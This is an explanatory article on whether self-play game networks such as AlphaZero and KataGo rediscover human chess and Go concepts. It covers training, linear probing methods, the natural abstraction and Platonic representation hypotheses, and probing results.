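# Whether Self-Play Systems Rediscover Human Concepts in Their Internal Representations

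## How self-play networks learn, and what it means for one to hold a human concept

AlphaZero, a program introduced by the AI company DeepMind in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, training on games against copies of itself without seeing any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the chess version overtook Stockfish, a champion program full of handcrafted chess knowledge, after four hours of training. It lost none of the games in a 100-game match against Stockfish.

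AlphaZero learned chess without being told what a good position looks like. A human concept here is a distinction that players already use and name, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) could reconstruct many such concepts from the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes. They also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from scores for such concepts. Early in training, a count of the pieces contributed most to the prediction. King safety became an important predictor only relatively late.

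In some sense, then, a network that never saw a human game contains something like king safety, and it is not obvious where this came from. Researchers had found familiar concepts in neural networks before, such as single neurons that respond to mountain tops or snow, but those networks had learned from data that people made and sorted, which AlphaZero did not have. Perhaps the concepts come from the game more than from the people who play it. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this, because it holds that many different learners in the same environment will form largely the same high-level concepts. Alternatively, the likeness may be shallow, and most of what the network computes may be unfamiliar to us. McGrath and colleagues point out that if strong networks share no concepts with people, faithful explanations of their decisions will be hard to understand.

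It is also not obvious what "contains" means, and much of the disagreement turns on that word.

### Some chess and Go vocabulary

Chess players count material, the pieces each side has left, usually with a pawn worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. A player with the bishop pair still has both bishops, one for the light squares and one for the dark. King safety is how well a king's own pawns and pieces shield it from attack. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), describes human players as moving the king to safety to lower the stress in the game. In a sacrifice, a player gives up material on purpose, often to attack the enemy king.

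In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever occupies or surrounds more of it at the end wins. A liberty is an empty point next to a stone or a connected group of stones. A group with no liberties is captured and removed from the board. In a ladder, one player threatens capture move after move and the other has only one way to run each time, so the stones zigzag across the board. The chase usually ends in capture at the edge, but a single distant stone in its path can save the fleeing stones. Joseki are established sequences of moves in the corners.

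### The training loop

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called its parameters θ. Both the parameters and the play start out random.

The network receives the board as a stack of planes, grids of the board's size that hold mostly ones and zeros. In chess, one 8×8 plane marks the pawns of the player to move, another marks that player's knights, and so on for six types of piece on each side. Two more planes record repetitions. AlphaZero stacks these 14 planes for the current position and the seven before it, then adds seven for matters such as castling rights, which makes 119. Go needs only 17. From this input *s* the network computes two outputs:

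$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy output **p** gives a probability for each move. The value output *v* predicts the game's result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The program does not simply play the most probable move. It first looks ahead through possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, using 800 simulations per move during training. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the value to the running average of every move along the line. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule for choosing a move *a* at each fork. The search takes the move with the highest

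$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

where *Q*ₐ is the average value found beyond the move so far, *P*ₐ is its policy probability, *n*ₐ counts how often the search has tried it, *n* is the total number of tries for all moves at that fork, and *c* is a constant. Moves with a high *P* get the early visits. As the visits to a move pile up, the second term shrinks and *Q* takes over.

Suppose the policy output gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.1. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 70 times, with an average value of −0.2, and B five times, with an average of +0.3. With *c* set to 1, A scores −0.2 + 0.6 × 10/71, about −0.12, while B scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 10/6, about 0.47, so the next simulation tries B. If B gets 640 of the 800 visits, the search assigns it a probability of 0.8, eight times the policy output's original 0.1.

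Training closes that gap. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way, with some random noise so that odd moves get a trial, and the rules supply the result *z* at the end. Each position from the game then serves as an example, paired with the search probabilities **π** and the result. Small adjustments to θ reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

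The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third, weighted by a separate constant *c*, keeps the parameters small. The updated network guides the next batch of games, where the search starts from better guesses and produces better targets. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. No term in the loss rewards having a concept. If a concept such as king safety appears, it is because it helps to predict searched moves and results, or because it is a by-product of something that does.

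AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came just before AlphaZero, was much stronger with search than without it. With search it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone, always playing the most probable move, reached 3,055. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's network without search because they were interested in the part of chess that resembles intuition. A concept missing from the network may therefore be one that search makes unnecessary.

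### What people still supply

A system trained without human games can still receive other human input. Silver and colleagues list what AlphaZero was given. It had the exact rules, which its search needs to generate positions and score finished games. Its input and output planes matched the grid of the board and encoded how the pieces move. The designers also scaled the random noise using the typical number of legal moves, and they counted chess and shogi games that ran too long as draws.

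The designers also chose to use a convolutional network, a type that came from image recognition, in which each square's new numbers depend on the squares immediately around it. This suits Go, where liberties depend on neighbouring points, but it suits chess less well because a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

This list includes the king but not king safety. The planes sort the pieces by type, so material is practically part of the input, and finding it inside the network would not be much of a discovery. King safety is a better test because it depends on the relative positions of many pieces.

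### The systems

Much of the research uses a small family of programs, and they do not all keep to self-play equally strictly.

AlphaGo Zero, the first of these systems, started from random play with only the stones as input, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo had started from thousands of human games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, with a separate network for each game. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not use the fact that a rotated or mirrored Go board is equivalent to the original.

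Leela Zero is a public replication for Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that its training data at times included games from ELF OpenGo, Facebook's own replication. ELF also learned by self-play, so this added no human games. But Leela Zero and ELF are therefore not independent learners, and a resemblance between them is weaker evidence that self-play converges.

Leela Chess Zero grew out of Leela Zero (ChessBase, *Leela Chess Zero*). It follows AlphaZero's method but spreads the training over many people's computers. Since 2022, it has used transformers, the type of network behind large language models (Chess Programming Wiki, *Leela Chess Zero*). *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines a version that has 15 layers and represents each square of the board with 768 numbers.

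KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, needs the most care because it was given some Go knowledge. It too starts from random play, and it surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Its input marks stones with one, two or three liberties and stones that a ladder would capture. During training, the network also has to predict the final score and who will own each point, though *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that these extra outputs are not used in actual games. When Wu removed the Go-specific inputs and two small endgame shortcuts, the network needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength, so the knowledge sped up learning but wasn't essential. Finding ladders represented inside KataGo would not show that it had rediscovered them, because they were in the input.

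Later KataGo networks are even further from pure self-play. KataGo's documentation mentions limited use of outside data at the end of the June 2020 run and in the public run that followed. *Adversarial policies in Go* adds that the public run has included hand-written positions since December 2022. That run had passed 106 million training games by late 2026, and KataGo's project site dates its move to transformers to August of that year. For any finding about KataGo, it therefore matters which checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at one point in training) the researchers used.

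### Activations and probes

These networks are built in layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those in the layer before. The numbers are called activations, and together they form the network's internal representation of the position. In the AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied, each of the 20 layers holds 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 unlabeled numbers per layer.

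A linear probe is a simple way to read a network's activations. The researcher first defines the concept as a function that assigns a number to any position. For the bishop pair, that number is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researcher then runs many positions through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a weighted sum of them to predict the concept. Finally, the researcher tests how well the sum predicts the concept on new positions.

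In an invented example, a probe uses three activations, with fitted weights of 2, 2 and 0. It subtracts 3 from the weighted sum and classifies the position as "bishop pair" if the result is above zero.

| Player to move has | First activation | Second activation | Third activation | Weighted sum minus 3 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bishops | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 + 1.6 + 0 − 3 = 0.4 | Pair |
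| Light-squared bishop only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 + 0.2 + 0 − 3 = −1.0 | No pair |
| Dark-squared bishop only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 1.8 + 0 − 3 = −1.0 | No pair |

The first activation evidently rises with a light-squared bishop and the second with a dark-squared one, while the third is unrelated to bishops. The researcher doesn't need to know this beforehand, because the weights come from fitting the probe. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations. McGrath and colleagues used a method that drives most of the weights to zero.

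Researchers keep probes this simple because an elaborate probe could work out the concept itself from almost any record of the board, so its success would not be evidence about the network. Even a simple probe must be compared with one trained on the raw input, because the input planes already mark every bishop and a weighted sum of them would detect most bishop pairs. The probe provides evidence that the network has computed something only if it does better on a layer's activations than on the raw input.

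### Four questions about a concept

The claim that a network "has" the concept of king safety can mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

A concept is decodable if a probe can read it from the network's activations, whether or not the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe's accuracy is only a proxy even for decodability. A probe trained to detect king safety, for example, may instead be detecting something that usually rises and falls with it, such as the number of pawns in front of a castled king.

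A network uses a concept if altering its internal representation of that concept changes the output in the way the concept's meaning implies. For example, shifting the activations towards "my king is in danger" should lower the value output and make defensive moves more probable. The finding that king safety predicts AlphaZero's evaluations does not show such use, because it is a correlation between Stockfish's king-safety scores and the value output, found without changing anything inside the network. McGrath and colleagues also note that altered activations may be unlike any that occur in normal play, in which case the output may be incoherent.

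A network can also use what it represents to varying degrees. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which some middle layer of Leela Chess Zero favours the winning move but the final output favours a different one. Most of these puzzles (87.3%) involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network's choice is a quiet move instead. The internal representation of the winning line still affects the output in these positions but does not determine it.

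One test of whether a network holds a concept is whether it applies the concept in unusual positions. Self-play produces the positions that come up when a program plays itself, and according to KataGo's documentation, some situations from human games do not occur there. A probe can easily miss failures in unusual positions. McGrath and colleagues drew their positions from 100,000 recorded games, which are mostly ordinary chess, and a concept that can be decoded in ordinary chess may fail in stranger positions. A person who understands liberties in Go can count them for a group of any shape. Whether a network's version of the concept is equally general has to be tested, preferably with an opponent that searches for positions where it fails. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* took that approach against KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public.

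Probes find only concepts that somebody has already defined. The reconstructions by McGrath and colleagues were incomplete, and the remainder could be noise, a limitation of the probes, or knowledge that people lack. AlphaGo Zero gives some reason to take the last possibility seriously. Silver and colleagues report that it discovered several human joseki on its own, then came to prefer previously unknown variants. A concept is legible if a person can learn to recognise and apply it, even if nobody had it before, and alien if people cannot grasp it or can only copy the machine's answers case by case. A network might have a finer concept of danger to the king than any grandmaster has, but a probe for textbook king safety would not show whether that concept was legible or alien.

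## Why separate learners might form the same concepts

Some arguments suggest that a self-play network's concepts should be familiar to us, and others that they should be alien. Most of these arguments are about the physical world, images or text, so it takes some work to apply them to a board game.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, divides it into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

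- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but you only need its angle to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth's main explanation for this is chaos. If balls bounce around in a sealed box, small uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can say where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone predicting the box's later behaviour can use only those three quantities, so different observers should settle on them.

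Wentworth proposes testing convergence by training an agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then looking for those abstractions in what it learned. Research on AlphaZero does nearly this, but it looks for textbook chess concepts in place of known abstractions. It therefore tests convergence and human-compatibility together, and a negative result could mean that either one fails.

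A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes a weaker version of the hypothesis, that natural abstractions are useful, from a stronger one, that they are unique. If they are only useful, a network may contain human concepts along with many others that would work equally well. Finding king safety in AlphaZero would be consistent with either version.

### Natural latents

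A latent is a quantity that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give two conditions under which one learner's latent must also be present in another's. Divide the observations into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent Λ is natural if it satisfies both of these:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda) \qquad\text{(mediation)}$$

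$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\approx 0 \qquad\text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that once you know Λ, knowing one part gives you no further information about the other. *H* is entropy, here the uncertainty in bits that remains about Λ once you know one part. Redundancy therefore means you can recover Λ from either part alone.

Suppose somebody flips a coin 2,000 times, and its true chance of heads is 0.7. The first 1,000 flips give 703 heads and the second 1,000 give 691. You can estimate the bias from either half with a typical error of about 0.015, so the bias roughly satisfies redundancy. It satisfies mediation exactly, because once you know the bias, the first half's result doesn't help you predict the second. If you didn't know the bias, the 703 heads would be a strong reason to expect about 700 in the second half.

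Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about both halves. Each uses a latent that satisfies mediation, but their latents may be very different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. Bob's latent must account for everything the two halves share. Alice's latent can be recovered from either half, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's latent must contain it.

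Conversely, only a natural latent comes with the guarantee. Bob could memorise the first half and use that as his latent, because it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if the first half alone determines it. Bob could equally have memorised the second half, so the second half alone must determine Alice's latent too.

The theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell work through a cruder latent, whether heads or tails has the majority in the first 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, there is initially one bit of uncertainty about this. Seeing the second 1,000 flips reduces it to 0.058 bits on average, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. For somebody who knows the bias, which mediates exactly, the theorem then limits the uncertainty about the majority to

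$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}} = 0 + 2\times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits.}$$

This is a real result, but it falls short of the hypothesis in two ways that matter for neural networks.

One is that "a function of" is a weak relation. Bob, who memorised 1,000 flips, has the bias only in the sense that he could count the heads. If he had encrypted the flips with a strong cipher, he would still have the bias in the theorem's sense, but nobody could extract it without the key. Critics raised this objection to earlier versions of the theory, which also dealt with information and ignored how a learner encodes it, and Wentworth agreed. When people say that a network shares our concepts, they mean that we could find those concepts in it without extraordinary effort.

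The other objection is that whether redundancy holds depends on how you divide the observations. A single flip reveals very little about a coin's bias, so redundancy fails if each flip is its own part. Wentworth replies that physical causes act locally, so the world comes with a preferred division into neighbouring regions. The critics were not convinced, because physicists also describe particles by their centre of mass and the distances from it, which mixes regions together. The 2025 theorem does not settle this, since it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on a division.

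### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest three causes. First, each additional task rules out some ways of representing the data. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best of the remaining ways. Third, training favours simple solutions, partly through explicit penalties such as the one on large parameter values in AlphaZero's loss.

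They tested this on language models and vision models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image *i*, the test finds the *k* images that the vision model represents most similarly, *N*ᵥ(*i*), and the *k* captions that the language model represents most similarly to the image's own caption, *N*ₗ(*i*). The score is the share of neighbours in common, averaged over all images:

$$s_i=\frac{|N_v(i)\cap N_l(i)|}{k}$$

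Better language models scored higher, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbours were shared. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Consider networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs that do not. At the optimum, the similarity such a network assigns to items *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant,

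$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If every image has exactly one caption and every caption exactly one image, these frequencies are the same for images and captions, and so both networks arrive at the same similarities. The proof needs this one-to-one match.

Later tests support only a narrower version of the empirical claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that several common similarity measures give unrelated networks positive scores, and that these scores rise as the networks get wider relative to the number of test items. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the scores further in deep networks. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffle how items are paired between networks, recompute the score each time, and count only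 similarity above this chance level. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the overlap in which items are neighbours remained.

This warning applies to game networks. AlphaZero's layers are very wide, and two 20-layer networks have 400 pairs of layers to choose from. A high similarity score on a few thousand positions would mean little without a shuffled comparison.

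Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even that vision and language models agree about neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection and may not be very similar to it. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Agreement held steady only when they counted more neighbours as the collection grew, which tests for broad categories.

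*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the contrast between local and overall agreement because earlier comparisons changed the scale and the kind of measure at the same time. It separates the two and finds that, at both scales, networks represent the same items as related, but the exact distances between items match much less. All three papers are consistent with some agreement between networks, but they differ on how detailed it is.

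The most useful result for self-play in Koepke and colleagues' paper may be a control, in which pairs of models that work with the same kind of data, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Two chess networks with the same input planes are such a pair, so we should expect them to resemble each other, perhaps in fine detail. That resemblance tells us little about whether either network resembles a human player, who learned from books, teachers and far fewer games.

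### Minds that carve the world differently

The opposing view is older than neural networks. Koepke and colleagues trace it to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that every organism lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, such as a tick's world of thermal gradients or a bat's world of echoes. The psychologist James Gibson added that what an animal perceives depends on what it can do. Wittgenstein similarly claimed that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a direct reply to Wentworth, argues against the hypothesis and covers much the same ground as another post, which calls natural abstractions observer-dependent.

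This view is somewhat plausible for chess. A person examines far fewer continuations than AlphaZero and gets tired. If people move the king to safety partly to make the game less stressful, as *Learning to Play* says, then their concept of king safety partly serves players who are afraid of overlooking something. A program that overlooks less might distinguish safe kings from unsafe ones differently, or might not need the distinction.

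Freeborn (2026) takes a position in between in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He argues that a network understands something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions, and that many networks meet this standard. But under his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, what they learn often doesn't match the natural variables of the subject, and their competence is frequently spread over many fragments, each reliable in its own area, with few general principles to unite them. Such a network could respond sensibly to an exposed king in many kinds of position without having any single quantity that corresponds to king safety.

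### Does any of this apply to a board game?

Wentworth's account of why details stop mattering does not carry over well to chess and Go. Chess has no chaos to erase information about a pawn's position, and moving a pawn one square can turn a win into a loss. In Go, a single stone on the far side of the board can decide a ladder. The information that matters far away may be the kind of detail that a good summary would discard.

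A player with unlimited time would need no summary, because the position and the rules determine the result under perfect play. A network needs summaries because it can do only a fixed amount of arithmetic before answering. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about learners who lack information, so it does not cover a chess network, which has all the information but limited time to use it. There may be a similar theorem about limited computation.

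Full visibility also makes the theorem's guarantee trivial to satisfy. The network receives the whole board, so its input already contains the information needed to compute any concept that is a function of the board, just as Bob's memorised flips contained the bias. The important question is whether the network has computed the concept in a form that its later layers can use.

Whether a concept is redundant also depends on how you divide the game into parts. If you divide the board into left and right halves, the bishop pair fails redundancy, since one bishop may stand on each side and neither half shows both. The bishop pair does much better if you divide the game by time, because a player with both bishops on move 20 usually still has them on move 22, so either position shows the pair. King safety and material also tend to persist, so they too are better candidates under this division.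 But Alice and Bob's theorem requires a latent that explains everything connecting those moments, and AlphaZero's training doesn't require one.

The proof behind the Platonic hypothesis needs a one-to-one match between observations, which two complete encodings of a chess position have but captions and photographs lack. If networks given different complete encodings of the same positions failed to converge, missing information could not be the reason, so board games are an unusually clean test. However, Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, and they warn that a specialised system may find shortcuts detached from reality. It is unclear whether chess is one task or thousands of related ones. The proof also does not cover AlphaZero, because AlphaZero doesn't learn by telling nearby pairs of observations from distant ones. There is little direct evidence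 on the question. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension from images and text to models of how actions change a situation as largely unexplored.

### AlphaZero as evidence, and its rivals

Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, took the findings of McGrath and colleagues as support for natural abstractions. Mini argued that AlphaZero settled on relatively interpretable abstractions despite having no human data. One example was that a simple formula fitted to the network's evaluations gives roughly the textbook piece values. In a footnote, Mini called this not very surprising, because chess is "somewhat of a toy example", but said the experiments still provided some evidence.

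That seems about right, though the amount of evidence depends on what else would have produced the same result, and several things would.

One reason separate learners might form the same concepts is that they share a task. Anyone trying to win at chess needs to know that a queen is worth more than a knight. This explanation only partly competes with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which also says that concepts come from the environment. But if the task alone explains the similarity, it should extend only to systems that learn to win at chess, a much narrower class than the "wide variety" of learners in the hypothesis.

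Separate learners might also form the same concepts because they share an encoding. Players and networks both start from 64 squares and six types of piece. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that, in general, a representation combines a trained network with the data it receives, so the network alone is unlikely to explain why two representations match. Comparisons with probes on the raw input and on an untrained network can help check for the effect of a shared encoding.

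People may also have unintentionally influenced the result. Huh and colleagues concede that designers often aim for systems that reason like humans, and that everyone builds for the same hardware. The tested concepts are also a biased sample, because many come from Stockfish. Its programmers included them to help it win, so they are the human concepts that another strong player is most likely to need.

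### What each view predicts

Phrases such as "a wide variety" and "approximately" make the natural abstraction hypothesis hard to refute after the fact, because a network that fails to converge on the same concepts can always be set aside. It is therefore better to fix the predictions first. Of these authors, only Mini was writing about AlphaZero's concepts, so the table extends the others' views to self-play.

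| View | Agreement between training runs | Decodable human concepts | Effect of altering a concept inside the network | What human concepts leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction (Wentworth) | High, even with a different architecture or encoding | Many, including ones that take real computation, such as king safety | Play changes as the concept implies | Little, or things that people can learn |
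| Shared broad structure (Koepke and colleagues) | High between networks with the same kind of input | Broad ones; fine distinctions only roughly | As expected for broad concepts | Fine distinctions between similar positions |
| Fractured understanding (Freeborn) | Similar results from different fragments | Good in familiar positions, patchy elsewhere | As expected in some kinds of position only | Many local rules |
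| Differently built minds | High between similar networks, whatever people think | Mainly ones close to the input or the result | Weak or unexpected | A lot, and much of it alien |
| Shared encoding | High until the encoding changes | About as many from the raw input or an untrained network | No particular prediction | No particular prediction |

Agreement between runs is the weakest of these tests, because almost every view predicts it for networks of the same design. It is informative when the architecture or the encoding differs. Agreement in play is even weaker evidence about concepts, because two runs may come to prefer the same openings through different internal processes. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks behave alike although their representations do not match.

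Decoding a concept from a network's activations is a better way to distinguish the views, provided that the concept is hard to decode from the raw board. Even then, a probe's success doesn't rule out a fractured understanding unless the probe also works on positions unlike those used to fit it.

Altering the network is a more demanding test than probing it. Wentworth claims that learners converge on using the same summaries as well as having them, so a concept that a probe can read but that never affects a move would count against his claim. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reaches a similar standard from philosophy. It argues that similar internal structure does not show that two systems represent the same thing, since the similarity may be a spurious correlation, and it suggests analysing what a representation does in a task.

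The part of a system's representations that known human concepts don't explain is the hardest to interpret. If it is small, that would count against the idea that the system thinks in alien ways. If it is large, the cause could be poor probes or concepts that people haven't thought of yet, which are compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis as long as people can learn them. It would be evidence of alien thinking only if someone had tried to teach it to people and failed.

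## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues retrained AlphaZero from random parameters to find out which human concepts they could decode from it. They saved checkpoints during training and fitted a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. Training ran for a million steps, slightly longer than for the original AlphaZero. Each step updated the network's parameters using 4,096 positions from recent self-play games.

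### Turning chess ideas into numbers

Many of the functions that define the concepts already existed inside Stockfish 8, a version of the chess engine from 2016. Sandmann and colleagues, who use the same functions to study Leela Chess Zero, note that Stockfish relied on a handwritten evaluation until 2020, when a small neural network took over most of that work. The handwritten evaluation scores several aspects of a position and combines them into a total. Besides material and king safety, the aspects include:

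- **mobility:** how freely the pieces can move
- **space:** how much room a player has behind the front line
- **threats:** attacks on enemy pieces
- **imbalance:** a correction for combinations of pieces, such as the bishop pair
- **passed pawns:** pawns that no enemy pawn can block or capture on their way to the far end of the board

Stockfish computes many of these for each player and for the difference between them, with separate scores for the middlegame and the endgame.

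McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, many of them patterns on the board. These include whether the player to move is in check, whether that player can capture the enemy queen, whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move, and whether one of the player's pawns is pinned, so that moving it would expose the king.

The positions came from human games in the archive of ChessBase, a chess software company. After removing duplicates, the researchers drew 100,000 positions for fitting each probe, 30,000 for tuning it and 30,000 for testing it. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the sample so that half the positions had the concept. This left fewer positions for rare concepts, but always at least 50,363 for fitting.

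### Fitting and scoring a probe

Write **z**ᵈ for the activations at layer *d* and *c*(*s*) for the value of the concept in position *s*. The probe *g* is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means finding the weights **w** that minimise

$$L\big(g_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{z}^d),\,c(s)\big)+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$$

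*L* is the squared error over the fitting positions. The second term is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so weights that do little to reduce the error end up at zero. Each probe has 16,384 weights fitted to about 100,000 positions, and without some penalty it would start to fit chance patterns in the sample. AlphaZero's own parameters stay fixed.

For concepts with a range of values, the score is *r*² on the test positions:

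$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(c_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i(c_i-\bar c)^2}$$

Here *cᵢ* is the true value in position *i*, *gᵢ* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose Stockfish gives four positions king-safety scores of −2, 0, 0 and +2, and a probe predicts −1, 0, 0 and +1. The squared errors add up to 2, against 8 for always predicting the average, so *r*² is 0.75. The probe ranks the positions correctly but predicts scores for the two extreme ones that are half their true size.

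For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. Because half the test positions contain the concept, the score can make a probe for a rare concept look more reliable than it is. If one position in 100 contained a mate threat, a probe with 90% accuracy both on positions with a threat and on those without would flag about 11 positions in every 100, and only about one of them would contain a threat.

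McGrath and colleagues connect *r*² to predictive V-information, which measures only the information that a limited observer can extract. For an observer restricted to weighted sums, this quantity is proportional to the best achievable *r*². If *r*² rises from one layer to the next, the network has done part of the computation that produces the concept.

### The controls

The study has three control probes. The first is trained on the raw input instead of a layer's activations, the second is trained on the activations of the untrained network, and the third is trained to predict random labels.

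The probes also need to be run on an untrained network, because a probe that does better on a trained layer than on the raw input does not show that training is responsible. An untrained layer mixes the input in thousands of arbitrary ways, and a few of those mixtures may happen to match a concept. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing research on language, reports that probes often extract a good deal of information from random networks.

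Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere, as they should, but this test is weaker than it looks. Random-label controls are best known from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied probes for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label that it kept wherever it occurred, so a probe could do well on new sentences by memorising words. They then subtracted the probe's score on this control task from its score on the real one. If a probe labelled 97% of words correctly on the real task and 92% on the control, the five-point difference would suggest that much of its accuracy could come from memorising words.

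Because chess positions in this dataset do not repeat, memorising a random label for each position cannot help a probe on the test positions. Even a very elaborate probe would score about zero on this random-label control. The control can catch a programming mistake or leaked test data, but it can't show whether the probe is computing the chess concept itself. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would give each arrangement of pawns around the king a random score that stays the same across games. The case for the AlphaZero probes depends instead on their simplicity.

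### What the probes found

For many concepts, probes did much worse on the raw board or an untrained network than on the trained network, whereas the shared-encoding view implies they should do about equally well. Scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, 3% of the way through training, and then climbed quickly. Within the trained network, scores typically rose through the first ten or so layers and then levelled off.

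| Concept | Where and when probes could decode it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | *r*² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 steps onwards |
| Opponent can checkmate in one move | Decodable, with accuracy rising through the whole network |
| Threats | Best in the early layers, then fading; in the strongest checkpoints, the match with Stockfish weakens |
| Material | Best in the early layers; after about 100,000 steps, harder to decode from the later ones |
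| Imbalance | Decodable from early layers but not from the last one |
| Many pawn concepts | Poorly decodable throughout |

The mate threat is probably the most convincing case in the table. To detect one from the board, you have to consider the opponent's possible moves, find one that gives check, and establish that the king has no escape, which a weighted sum of the input planes cannot do. The total score is less convincing because it includes material, which is close to a weighted sum of the input, so its rise above the raw-input score is more informative than the 0.75.

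The fading of some concepts is informative too, because of how the network passes information along. Each layer adds its own result to the activations it receives:

$$\mathbf{z}^{d+1}=\mathbf{z}^{d}+f_d(\mathbf{z}^{d})$$

Anything a probe can read at layer 5 therefore stays readable at layer 15 unless the layers in between add something that obscures it. Material becomes harder to read in the later layers, which suggests that the network learned to overwrite a plain piece count with something else.

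McGrath and colleagues interpret the levelling-off after layer 10 as a sign that the network has finished computing these concepts by then. The later layers may be choosing moves, or computing features that aren't on the researchers' list of concepts. Human concepts explain the first half of the network much better than the second. In a separate search without labels, the researchers could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers.

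A second training run from different random initial parameters gave similar results, so the findings are not specific to one initialization. Both runs used the same architecture and encoding, so almost every view in the previous section would predict this similarity.

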